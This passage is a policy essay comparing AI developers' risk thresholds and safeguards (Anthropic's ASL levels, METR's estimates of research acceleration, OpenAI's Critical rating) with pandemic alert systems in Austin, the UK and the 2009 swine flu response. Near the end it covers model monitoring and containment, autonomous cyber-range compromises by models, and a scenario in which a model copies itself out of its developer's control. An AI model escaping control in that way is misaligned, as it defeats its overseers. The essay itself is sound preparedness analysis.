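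The alternative is to respond when any one measure crosses its threshold. A jump in capability would then trigger a response even if perplexity had not moved, as would a sharp fall in perplexity even if the model had passed every safety test. This produces more false alarms. With four independent measures, each wrong 5% of the time when there is no danger, at least one gives a false alarm about 19% of the time. That is tolerable if the first response is minor, such as a week of closer testing, but much less so if it is a halt to training. The simple numbers can therefore be grounds for an investigation, with more disruptive steps based on slower but more relevant evidence.

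Some dangers will not cross any threshold, just as Ebola in Congo did not trigger the insurance. In those cases, the person a framework names to deal with surprises can restrict a model anyway, acting as the cash window's steering body did. That person should be able to use their judgement only to add restrictions. If they could also dismiss a measurement that had crossed its threshold, the trigger would become merely advisory again.

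## Setting the threshold early enough

After choosing a measure, a framework's author must decide how high it can rise before someone has to act. Acting only once the measure reaches its limit is usually too late. If a city orders a lockdown only when its last intensive-care bed is full, the number of patients will keep rising for a week or two, because the next patients have already caught the virus.

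### Working back from the limit

Suppose the number of patients doubles every *d* days and a response takes *L* days to work. In that time the number doubles L/d times, so a city that acts at a threshold of T patients ends up with T × 2^(L/d). To stay within a maximum of M, it has to act at:

T = M × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose a city has 1,000 intensive-care beds and a lockdown takes 12 days to stop the rise in critically ill patients. If their number doubles every four days, it will double three times before the lockdown works. The city therefore has to lock down at 125 patients, one-eighth of its capacity, when 875 beds are still empty. If it waits for 250 patients, it will end up with 2,000. If the number doubles every three days, the threshold falls to one-sixteenth of capacity, or about 62 patients.

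A one-day error in the doubling time therefore doubles or halves the threshold. Officials seldom know the doubling time that precisely in the first weeks, because reported cases also rise when laboratories test more people. If the hospital figures are also three days out of date, the lead time is 15 days, and with a four-day doubling time the threshold drops from 125 to 74.

The formula assumes that growth is steady until the response works and then stops at once. In a real epidemic, beds free up as patients leave, people change their behaviour before they are ordered to, and a lockdown slows the spread gradually. The formula therefore gives only a first estimate, but it explains why a well-placed threshold looks far too cautious when someone has to act on it.

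### The same sum for an AI model

One measure of AI ability is METR's estimate of the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about these estimates, puts the doubling time of this length at about three and a half months, down from seven.

Suppose a developer decides that a model able to complete 800-hour tasks would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. The developer tests its models every three months, so an ability could appear just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. It then needs a month to analyse the results and decide, and three months to build the safeguards, which makes the lead time seven months.

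| Developer's situation | Lead time | Threshold if ability doubles every 7 months | Threshold if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | 7 months | 400 hours | 200 hours |
| Tests every six months | 10 months | about 300 hours | about 110 hours |
| Tests every three months, safeguards already built | 4 months | about 540 hours | about 360 hours |

The last row is the most useful for a developer. If they build safeguards in advance, they can set a higher threshold without losing protection, and so have fewer false alarms.

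Anthropic tried something similar in its first policy in 2023. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still have to grow sixfold in scale, or about 2.6 doublings, to become dangerous. In a review a year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had also finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush, which may well have improved the tests but also reduced the lead time.

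The figures in the table are more precise than any real AI threshold can be. A hospital can count its beds, but nobody knows whether danger begins at 80, 800 or 8,000 hours. The doubling time is also uncertain, and according to the forum post it may partly reflect METR's choice of tasks, which are all about coding. Many other scales have no meaningful doubling time, because a model that scores 150 on an index of benchmarks is not twice as capable as one that scores 75.

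Ability can also jump when a developer finishes a new model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

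A developer can still use the formula to compare options, for instance to see how much margin it loses by testing half as often, but not to show that 200 hours is safe.

### The price of a false alarm

An earlier threshold produces more false alarms, and each one has a cost. By a simple rule long familiar to weather forecasters, acting is worthwhile when the probability of harm is greater than C/A, where C is the cost of acting and A is the loss that acting would avoid if the danger is real.

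Suppose a developer could delay a release to add safeguards, at a cost of $100 million. The safeguards would prevent $5 billion of damage if somebody would otherwise have used the model for a major attack. The developer should delay if the probability of such an attack is above 100 million divided by 5 billion, or 2%. If a model with the dangerous ability has a one in ten chance of being used for such an attack, the developer should act once it is 20% sure that the model has the ability, before it thinks the ability is likely.

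If a developer delays whenever the probability is exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. The 50 delays cost $5 billion in total, which equals the damage prevented by the one that was needed, so the developer breaks even.

This example assumes that the developer can estimate the probability, that money is a fair measure of both sides, that the safeguards work, and that waiting would bring no new information. It also assumes that false alarms do not make people less willing to respond to later alarms, which is doubtful once there have been a dozen.

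The most important assumption is that the decision-maker counts everyone's losses. Suppose the developer would bear only $500 million of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. Considering only its own money, it would delay if the probability of an attack were above 20%. That probability can't exceed 10% even if the model certainly has the ability, so the developer would never delay. This is a strong reason to fix the threshold in advance and have outsiders review it.

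The rule is harder to apply to the catastrophes that AI frameworks cover. If the possible damage is $5 trillion, the developer should act at a probability of 0.002%, but nobody can tell a risk of 0.002% from one of 0.02%. The rule supports cheap precautions at almost any level of suspicion, but is little help in deciding on expensive ones.

### Austin's alert stages

Austin, Texas, used an alert system that accounted for both lead time and false alarms. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers and local officials designed it in April and May 2020. They agreed on two aims: to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed and to limit costly restrictions to the shortest possible time.

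The system's four stages ran from blue (masks and distancing recommended) through yellow and orange to red (a stay-at-home order). The city moved between them based on the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions. The designers rejected case counts because they depended on the amount of testing, and deaths because they arrived about three weeks too late.

To find the thresholds, the researchers simulated the epidemic 300 times. They assumed that a day in each stage cost ten times as much as a day in the stage below, and that the city had to stay in a stage for at least two weeks. Then they looked for the cheapest set of thresholds that kept intensive care within its 331 beds in at least 95% of the simulations. In October 2020 these thresholds were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. They tested them and other policies on 300 new simulations.

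| Policy | Condition for the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds | Median days in the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's optimised thresholds | More than 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 |
| The same method with only yellow and red | More than 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 |
| Thresholds that protect hospital beds overall | More than 200 admissions a day | 20% | 0 |
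| French criteria | COVID-19 patients in more than 60% of intensive-care beds | 38% | 39 |
| Harvard criteria | More than 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 0% | 42 |

The French threshold starts the strictest stage when COVID-19 patients fill 60% of the beds. In Austin, that would have meant waiting for 199 patients. The number could then grow by only two-thirds, less than one doubling, before it passed the city's capacity of 331. Starting that late would have left a high chance of running out of beds, and the city would still have spent more than five weeks in lockdown. The Harvard criteria would have been safe but would have kept the city in lockdown three times as long as Austin's own.

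In October the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Under the formula above, that cut would lower every threshold by 40%. The researchers recalculated and told the city to enter orange and red earlier. City officials feared that announcing the change immediately would undermine public trust, so they waited until admissions began to rise again.

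Austin moved to red on 23 December 2020. The number of patients in intensive care peaked twenty days later, on 12 January, just under the limit of 200. The city returned to orange on 9 February after 48 days in red, compared with a median of 14 days in the simulations with the larger capacity.

By late March 2021 Austin's county had recorded 73 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in the county that includes Houston. That comparison is weak evidence for the thresholds, because the places differed in many other ways and some of the people who evaluated the system also worked for the city. The near miss in January is more informative. A threshold based on the old capacity would probably have triggered action too late, and the city avoided that because somebody had checked the assumptions every week.

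Admissions could also give false alarms. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, the pilot study for the system, points out that an outbreak in a nursing home or among construction workers could set off an unnecessary lockdown for everyone.

### A week earlier in England

The UK had no such threshold for a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) concludes that by the time ministers first considered a mandatory lockdown, it was too late to avoid one. The government issued advice on isolation and distancing on 16 March 2020 and imposed the lockdown on 23 March. According to the inquiry, a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

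The inquiry's announcement attributes this to "modelling" without naming the model, but the number matches a result that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2021. They fitted an epidemic model to English data on hospital patients, deaths, tests and care homes, then reran it with the lockdown a week earlier. Estimated first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600. The uncertainty range for the second figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down a week earlier could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to more than 30,000 lives.

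David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University, called the estimate "simply not credible" in UnHerd (2025). He cites an analysis of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average, and another that found no lower excess mortality in countries that acted earlier. He also cites the statistician Simon Wood, who calculated that infections in England were already falling before each of the three national lockdowns. And he complains that the inquiry never weighed the harm lockdowns did against the benefits it claims for them.

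The 3% figure does not directly contradict the estimate, because an average over many places and dates is weak evidence about one week in which infections were growing fast. Wood's argument is a more serious objection. If infections peaked before 23 March, the advice of 16 March and people's own caution had already stopped the epidemic's growth, and the legal order accounts for less of the decline. But this argument is about which measure worked, and the same voluntary measures might still have saved many lives if they had begun a week earlier. The inquiry also says that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

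The estimate that acting a week earlier would have cut deaths by about half is also more modest than it looks. If infections had been doubling every three or four days until the lockdown, the cut would have been 70% to 80%. A cut of about half implies a doubling time of just over seven days, so the estimate is consistent with an epidemic that had already slowed considerably. The exact number is still doubtful, but the case for acting earlier in some form does not depend on it. Paton's complaint about costs is fair, since the cost-loss rule needs the cost of acting as well as the loss it would prevent.

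### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

AI developers have sometimes acted before they were sure a threshold had been crossed. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that it had.

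Anthropic could do so because it had started early, publishing its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. GovAI reports that Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic and in charge of rewriting its policy, later stressed how much effort the safeguards had taken. If the company had waited for a firm result before starting, it would have had to hold the model back for months or release it without the protections.

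The precaution may have been a false alarm. The laboratory trial with novices, which used leading models from that summer, found no clear benefit from AI, though it was too small to rule one out. Even if the alarm was false, the decision would not be wrong under the cost-loss rule, because the safeguards' drawbacks were moderate, mainly extra computing power and refusals of legitimate questions, while the loss they were meant to prevent was enormous. Anthropic also had reason to expect that its next models would need the safeguards anyway.

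### A moving definition of automated research

The threshold for automated AI research is harder to set because the danger is the speed of progress. If AI systems make AI research much faster, capabilities could advance too quickly for any safeguard or testing schedule to keep up. In the formula, the doubling time shrinks while the lead time stays the same. Anthropic has changed its definition of this threshold several times.

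| Version in force from | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two levels: a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and one that can dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| February 2026 | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a note that it means progress in AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
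| July 2026 | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that the company observes or expects |

The February change removed the lower level, which had worked as an early warning, while Anthropic was finding that level hard to rule out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

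The April clarification matters because the two readings are far apart, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If each contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

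Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, researchers must work nine times as fast to make methods improve three times as fast. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. A threshold at doubled productivity would therefore have triggered long before one at doubled progress, and would have given much more warning.

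The July version restored some of that warning by letting Anthropic act on what it expects. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the doubling must be measured against the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

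### METR's estimate of the acceleration

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. A private version of its risk report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures.

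METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

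Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the public part of the evidence, a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

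METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI, since the threshold depends on it. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

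Outsiders can't check most of this and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern when the danger is acceleration.

A threshold of two lies well inside an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so people with the same data could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it, and they did. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded from the published report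 that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

The policy could have reduced this argument by stating how likely a crossing has to be. If a one-in-five chance were enough, as in the example of the delayed release, nobody would have needed to decide whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03.

### Met on a forecast

In the October documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. In early November it added that this had happened before. Benchmark scores reflect the quality of research done in previous months, so their trend lags behind the research. METR's review of the July models appeared in November, almost four months later. At twice the old speed, Anthropic would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress in the meantime.

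On 9 November the company said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the declaration was about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

The forecast added lead time but reduced transparency. An outside evaluator could examine the acceleration in past data, but Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when. It also redacted forecasts from METR's report. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the company made its declaration too early, perhaps to impress investors, or too late.

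Forecasts are also often wrong, and here informed people had made the dangerous mistake of expecting too little acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their errors are a reason to act well before the central forecast reaches the threshold.

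The consequences of declaring a threshold met also affect how early a company does so. GovAI reports that Anthropic justified its February rewrite partly by saying that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold met, because that could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Since February 2026, meeting the threshold for automated research has committed Anthropic to pursuing goals on a safety roadmap that it does not treat as binding.

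## Deciding what happens when the threshold is reached

A trigger can be met on time and still lead to the wrong action. Under the UK's pandemic strategy, officials were to move to the next stage once a virus was spreading steadily among people with no link to a known case. That happened in March 2020, and officials roughly followed the strategy. They ended most testing and contact tracing outside hospitals just as infections were starting to rise rapidly.

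### From "contain" to "delay"

On 3 March 2020 the government published an action plan whose stages included "contain", "delay" and "mitigate". In the contain stage, Public Health England would find infected people and trace their contacts. In the delay stage, the government would slow the spread to make the peak lower and push it back, preferably to summer, when hospitals are less busy.

Ministers announced the move to the "delay" phase on 12 March. Anyone with a new cough or a fever was told to stay at home for seven days. Laboratories kept their tests mainly for hospital patients, and Public Health England stopped tracing the contacts of most people who fell ill. The advice to quarantine whole households and avoid social contact came only on 16 March, so for four days the government had replaced its main measure against the virus with very little.

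The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, and that scientific experts had not advised a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Pym, the BBC's health editor, reports that Whitty also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment, and thought it best to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. The WHO did so on 11 March, and the UK changed stage the next day. The inquiry called this "the wrong approach". It was also odd to wait for the WHO, because the 2011 strategy had dropped the WHO's phases as triggers after they came too late for the UK in 2009.

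Switching to the same response earlier would have done little good, because it would only have ended contact tracing sooner. The country needed a different second stage, with measures strong enough to replace the ones it was giving up. The response also ended community testing, so officials had to make later decisions with much less information about how fast the virus was spreading and what symptoms it caused.

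### Influenza doctrine and the shortage of tests

There is good evidence that officials ran out of tests and tracers. According to the minutes of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, Public Health England could handle five new cases a week in mid-February, which produced about 800 contacts. SAGE thought this capacity might rise to 50 cases a week. By 12 March the UK was confirming more than 100 new cases a day, and Vallance estimated that between 5,000 and 10,000 people were infected. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026, is the most recent official account. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* summarises it as finding that a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity led to the halt, even though the UK had developed a reliable test in January.

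But officials also believed that the halt was right. In February SAGE expected tracing to stop being useful once the virus was spreading steadily in the UK, which the influenza strategy also assumed. On 26 March Jenny Harries, England's deputy chief medical officer, was still defending the change, saying that such measures stop being appropriate at a certain point in a pandemic, which suggests that she did not see the halt only as a response to a shortage.

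The two explanations are compatible. The shortage of tests determined when tracing stopped, because no doctrine could have kept it going in mid-March with so few tests. The doctrine explains much of the shortage, since a government has little reason to build a large system for a measure it plans to abandon soon. It also explains why the halt caused so little alarm inside government. In May 2020 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote that "capacity drove strategy, rather than strategy driving capacity". That is fair for March, but in the years before, the strategy had kept capacity small.

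The UK lacked the capacity to continue contact tracing, and its doctrine did not treat running out of capacity as an emergency. New Zealand was also short of capacity, but because its government wanted to eliminate the virus, it used its early lockdown to build up tracing. South Korea had neither problem and kept tracing through thousands of cases.

### A tracing service that came eleven weeks late

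The government eventually built the tracing capacity it had lacked. Dido Harding, who ran NHS Test and Trace, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called her on 5 May 2020 and asked her to lead it. That was 54 days after community tracing had stopped. The service opened on 28 May, 77 days after the halt, with about 25,000 contact tracers.

No threshold could have been early enough for a response that slow. If infections double every four days, they double about 19 times in 77 days, growing roughly 600,000-fold. Suppose the finished service could trace 10,000 cases a week. To have it ready before cases passed that limit, the government would have had to start building it when there was a small fraction of one case a week, which means before the outbreak.

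A faster build would have helped, but less than one might hope. Harding's team took 23 days from the prime minister's call to the launch, and it relied on laboratories that the government had been expanding since March. Even in 23 days, cases would have doubled nearly six times, so a government that started building on the day of the trigger would have needed to set the trigger at about one-fiftieth of the planned capacity. Expanding the existing service was no substitute either, because SAGE's hoped-for increase from five cases a week to 50 would have added about 13 days.

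The lockdown had stopped the growth by the time the new service started, so there were fewer people to trace. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that up to mid-June the service's call handlers had spent about 1% of their paid hours working on cases.

After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the UK's Health Protection Agency reported that it had never been set up to provide a containment service and had to create one from scratch. A decade later, its successor, Public Health England, had still not been equipped to provide one on a large scale.

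### The vaccine contracts of 2009

In the same pandemic, another response was ready in time but turned out to be too big. Governments had signed advance purchase agreements with vaccine manufacturers, and some of these came into force when the WHO declared phase 6, its highest level, on 11 June 2009. The WHO defined phase 6 by how far a virus had spread, regardless of how ill it made people, and most people who caught swine flu did not need hospital treatment.

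The UK ordered 132 million doses from Baxter and GlaxoSmithKline, slightly more than two per person. It later emerged that one dose could be enough. About 4.88 million doses went to people in priority groups in England, and The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reported that the health department still held just over 20 million doses in England.

Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the UK's response to swine flu. She judged it "proportionate and effective", according to Research Professional News' *Swine flu review in 2010 called for a wiser vaccine plan*, but wanted more flexible contracts. Sources differ on whether the government could cancel its vaccine contracts. Williams reported in *Public Finance* that it used a break clause with Baxter but had none with GlaxoSmithKline, while *The Independent* quotes the review as finding no such clause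 in either advance agreement. Both can be right if Baxter accepted the clause in a later contract. Either way, the government had promised to buy a large quantity of vaccine before it knew how much it needed.

Some critics accused the WHO of declaring phase 6 early to enrich the manufacturers. In *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), an independent committee with access to internal documents reported no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, the decision. If anything, the WHO had delayed until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. The committee did criticise the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for handling their possible conflicts of interest poorly, both of which fed the suspicion.

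The committee also warned against judging the response by what people learned later. Countries had to order vaccine while it was still very uncertain how severe the pandemic would be. In a study of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the eventual estimate of deaths.

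So the order itself was defensible. Waiting for certainty would have meant joining the back of the queue, and Hine called it a significant achievement that, for the first time, a pandemic vaccine was available while the virus was still making people ill. The problem was that a measure of spread had triggered a response suited to a severe disease. The WHO's committee recommended simpler phases, a more flexible response to different scenarios, and a separate assessment of severity based on several indicators, such as rates of hospital admission and death. Thresholds that don't change the response mostly add confusion, and the committee also noticed that the WHO had more phases than distinct responses.

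### Fixed responses and prepared options

A fixed response is quick and leaves little to argue about. The UK Vaccine Industry Group's *H1N1 (Swine flu) Response Review* credits the advance agreements with avoiding complex negotiations at a time of intense pressure. The group represents manufacturers, and the industry profited from the contracts, but the point is sound because a government that starts bargaining after the declaration will wait longer and probably pay more.

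The weakness of a fixed response is that it has to suit every event that triggers it. The UK's was much too large for the disease in 2009 and much too weak in 2020. Hine's team asked officials to explore "more flexible, evidence-based triggers" instead of relying on WHO and UK alert levels, according to *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. British officials had already shown some of that flexibility. Their central crisis machinery was supposed to start at the WHO's phase 4, but the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's emergency planning unit, records that uncertain news from Mexico prompted officials to meet on 26 April 2009, the day before the WHO declared that phase.

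The drawback of flexibility is that somebody has to choose among the options during the crisis, under the political fears that a trigger is meant to keep out of the decision. The cheapest option will often look the most reasonable. An option is also of little use if nobody has built the capacity to carry it out. Ministers could have chosen mass contact tracing in March 2020, but no agency was able to do it.

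A better design sets a minimum response that always follows when the threshold is reached, and prepares stronger measures that the decision-maker can add. For vaccines, a government might commit to buying enough for the people at highest risk and pay to reserve production for everyone else, which it would have to confirm or cancel by a set date. Cancelling would still cost something, but far less than buying tens of millions of unwanted doses.

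A plan also needs conditions for ending the response. The HPA complained that planners before 2009 had developed no triggers for starting actions or, "as importantly", for stopping them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry similarly found that in 2020 none of the UK's four governments entered lockdown with a strategy for when or how to leave it. If people know what would end a burdensome measure, they accept it more readily, and officials are less likely to lift it just because people are tired of it.

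### What Anthropic's ASL-3 required

ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards in Anthropic's earlier policies, is the clearest case among AI frameworks of a response that was specified and built beforehand. Its deployment standard was meant to stop people from using a released model to help make chemical or biological weapons, and its security standard was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights.

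For the first part, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users send to the model and what it writes back, and block dangerous content. For the second, its May 2025 announcement described more than a hundred security controls. Some required two people to approve access to the model's weights, and another limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. The weights of a large model are large files, so a thief who can only copy them out slowly is likely to be noticed before finishing.

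Anthropic stated the limits of both standards. The deployment standard was aimed mainly at attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise, and the security standard at criminals and similar groups. Anthropic did not claim that it could keep out the best-equipped state agencies. Naming the expected attackers makes a safeguard much easier to judge, just as a flood wall built for a two-metre surge is easier to judge than one built for "severe weather".

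Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and concluded in February 2026 that doing so had been feasible at a reasonable cost. It also reports that some other developers have adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own work, and its conclusion covers whether the safeguards were practical, not how many determined attackers they would stop. But the episode does counter the objection that if-then commitments are only words, because the requirement led Anthropic's staff to build safeguards they might otherwise have put off.

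### Why the higher levels stayed undefined

Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, reasoning that nobody could specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. In 2023 its models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks alone, so a detailed ASL-4 written in 2023 might well have been designed for the wrong kind of system, much as the UK had planned for influenza rather than a coronavirus.

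A company that leaves a level blank has to fill it in when the threshold is close, while customers and competitors are pressing it to release. It is then tempted to define the level so that its existing safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have made the higher levels easy to comply with in this way, and says this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

It now believes that some of the safeguards it once had in mind may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Its example is protecting model weights from theft, for which RAND, an American research institute, has described five levels of security. The highest, SL5, is supposed to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND considered this level "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

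In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, in the same rewrite that dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic is right that a promise nobody can keep is a poor basis for planning, but a company that cannot protect a model against a foreign state can still decline to train it. Karnofsky's original example included that option, since a developer unable to meet the conditions was not supposed to keep the model at all. Keeping the promise is "impossible" partly because it would put the company at too great a disadvantage while competitors carry on. That is a serious problem, but it needs a different remedy from a missing technology.

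When a safeguard depends on outside help, a framework can name the help required, say who has asked for it and by when, and state what the developer will do in the meantime. This is more useful than leaving the safeguard out or presenting it as available when it isn't. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by promising that its risk reports will describe the gaps between its own measures and those it recommends for the industry.

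### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had not defined its highest safeguards either, but its 2025 framework sets a default. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The company therefore bears the delay caused by its own unfinished work.

The default was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra down while it strengthened its monitoring and containment. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by November, so the interruption was real but short. OpenAI itself decided what the new standard was and whether it had met it.

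OpenAI was building part of its response after the trigger, which is the mistake the UK made with contact tracing. This was less risky for OpenAI because a developer can stop the growth of its own model while it works on the safeguards. In the formula, a halt makes the doubling time infinite, so a long lead time does much less harm. A government can pause the spread of a virus only by accepting the harms of a lockdown.

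A halt leaves some dangers in place. A thief could steal the weights of a paused model as easily as those of one in training. If RAND's judgement still holds, no company could reliably stop the most capable states from stealing such a model. Competitors may also reach the same level while the first developer waits.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since published independent test results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). It reported that both models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised the network. The institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating for both models.

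The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was right to treat the threshold as crossed. It doesn't show whether the response works, because the safeguards that make up the response were off. A full check would repeat the exercise with the safeguards on and with people trying to get around them.

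### Who has to be told

Frameworks mostly require action inside the company, but many of the people who would have to deal with a dangerous model are outside it. If a model can break into well-defended systems, hospitals and power companies need time to strengthen theirs. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes several laws and codes that now require developers to inform the authorities.

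| Rule | What has to be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

All of these deadlines start from an incident, when the time to prepare has already passed. The EU code also contains something closer to an early warning. Developers who sign it define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might reach it so that the authorities can prepare. The warning is only as good as the developers' forecasts, but even a rough estimate of when a pandemic might begin would have been useful to a health ministry in 2019.

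Acting on a report is also harder than receiving one. The International Health Regulations require countries to report outbreaks to the WHO and to maintain the capacity to detect and respond to them. When the WHO's review committee examined countries' progress, only 128 of 194 had answered a questionnaire, and as few as 10% of those had fully established the required capacities. The regulations had no enforceable sanctions. An AI reporting rule could fail similarly if the office that receives the reports has no engineers, no legal powers and nobody on duty at night.

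### Proposals for AI emergency response

China has gone further than most countries in planning for what happens after something goes wrong. Its emergency law divides emergency management into four phases, which are prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Official guidelines issued in September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI services and separately sort incidents into four levels of severity. The WHO had no such separate severity scale in 2009. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend adding frontier safety frameworks to cover catastrophes, but they expect these to help only with the first two phases and compare them to fire-resistant buildings as opposed to fire escapes.

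Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how different organisations would act together if prevention failed. Each organisation would make its first important decisions during the crisis, without knowing what the others intended. Some of his scenarios fall between the usual categories, such as one in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself.

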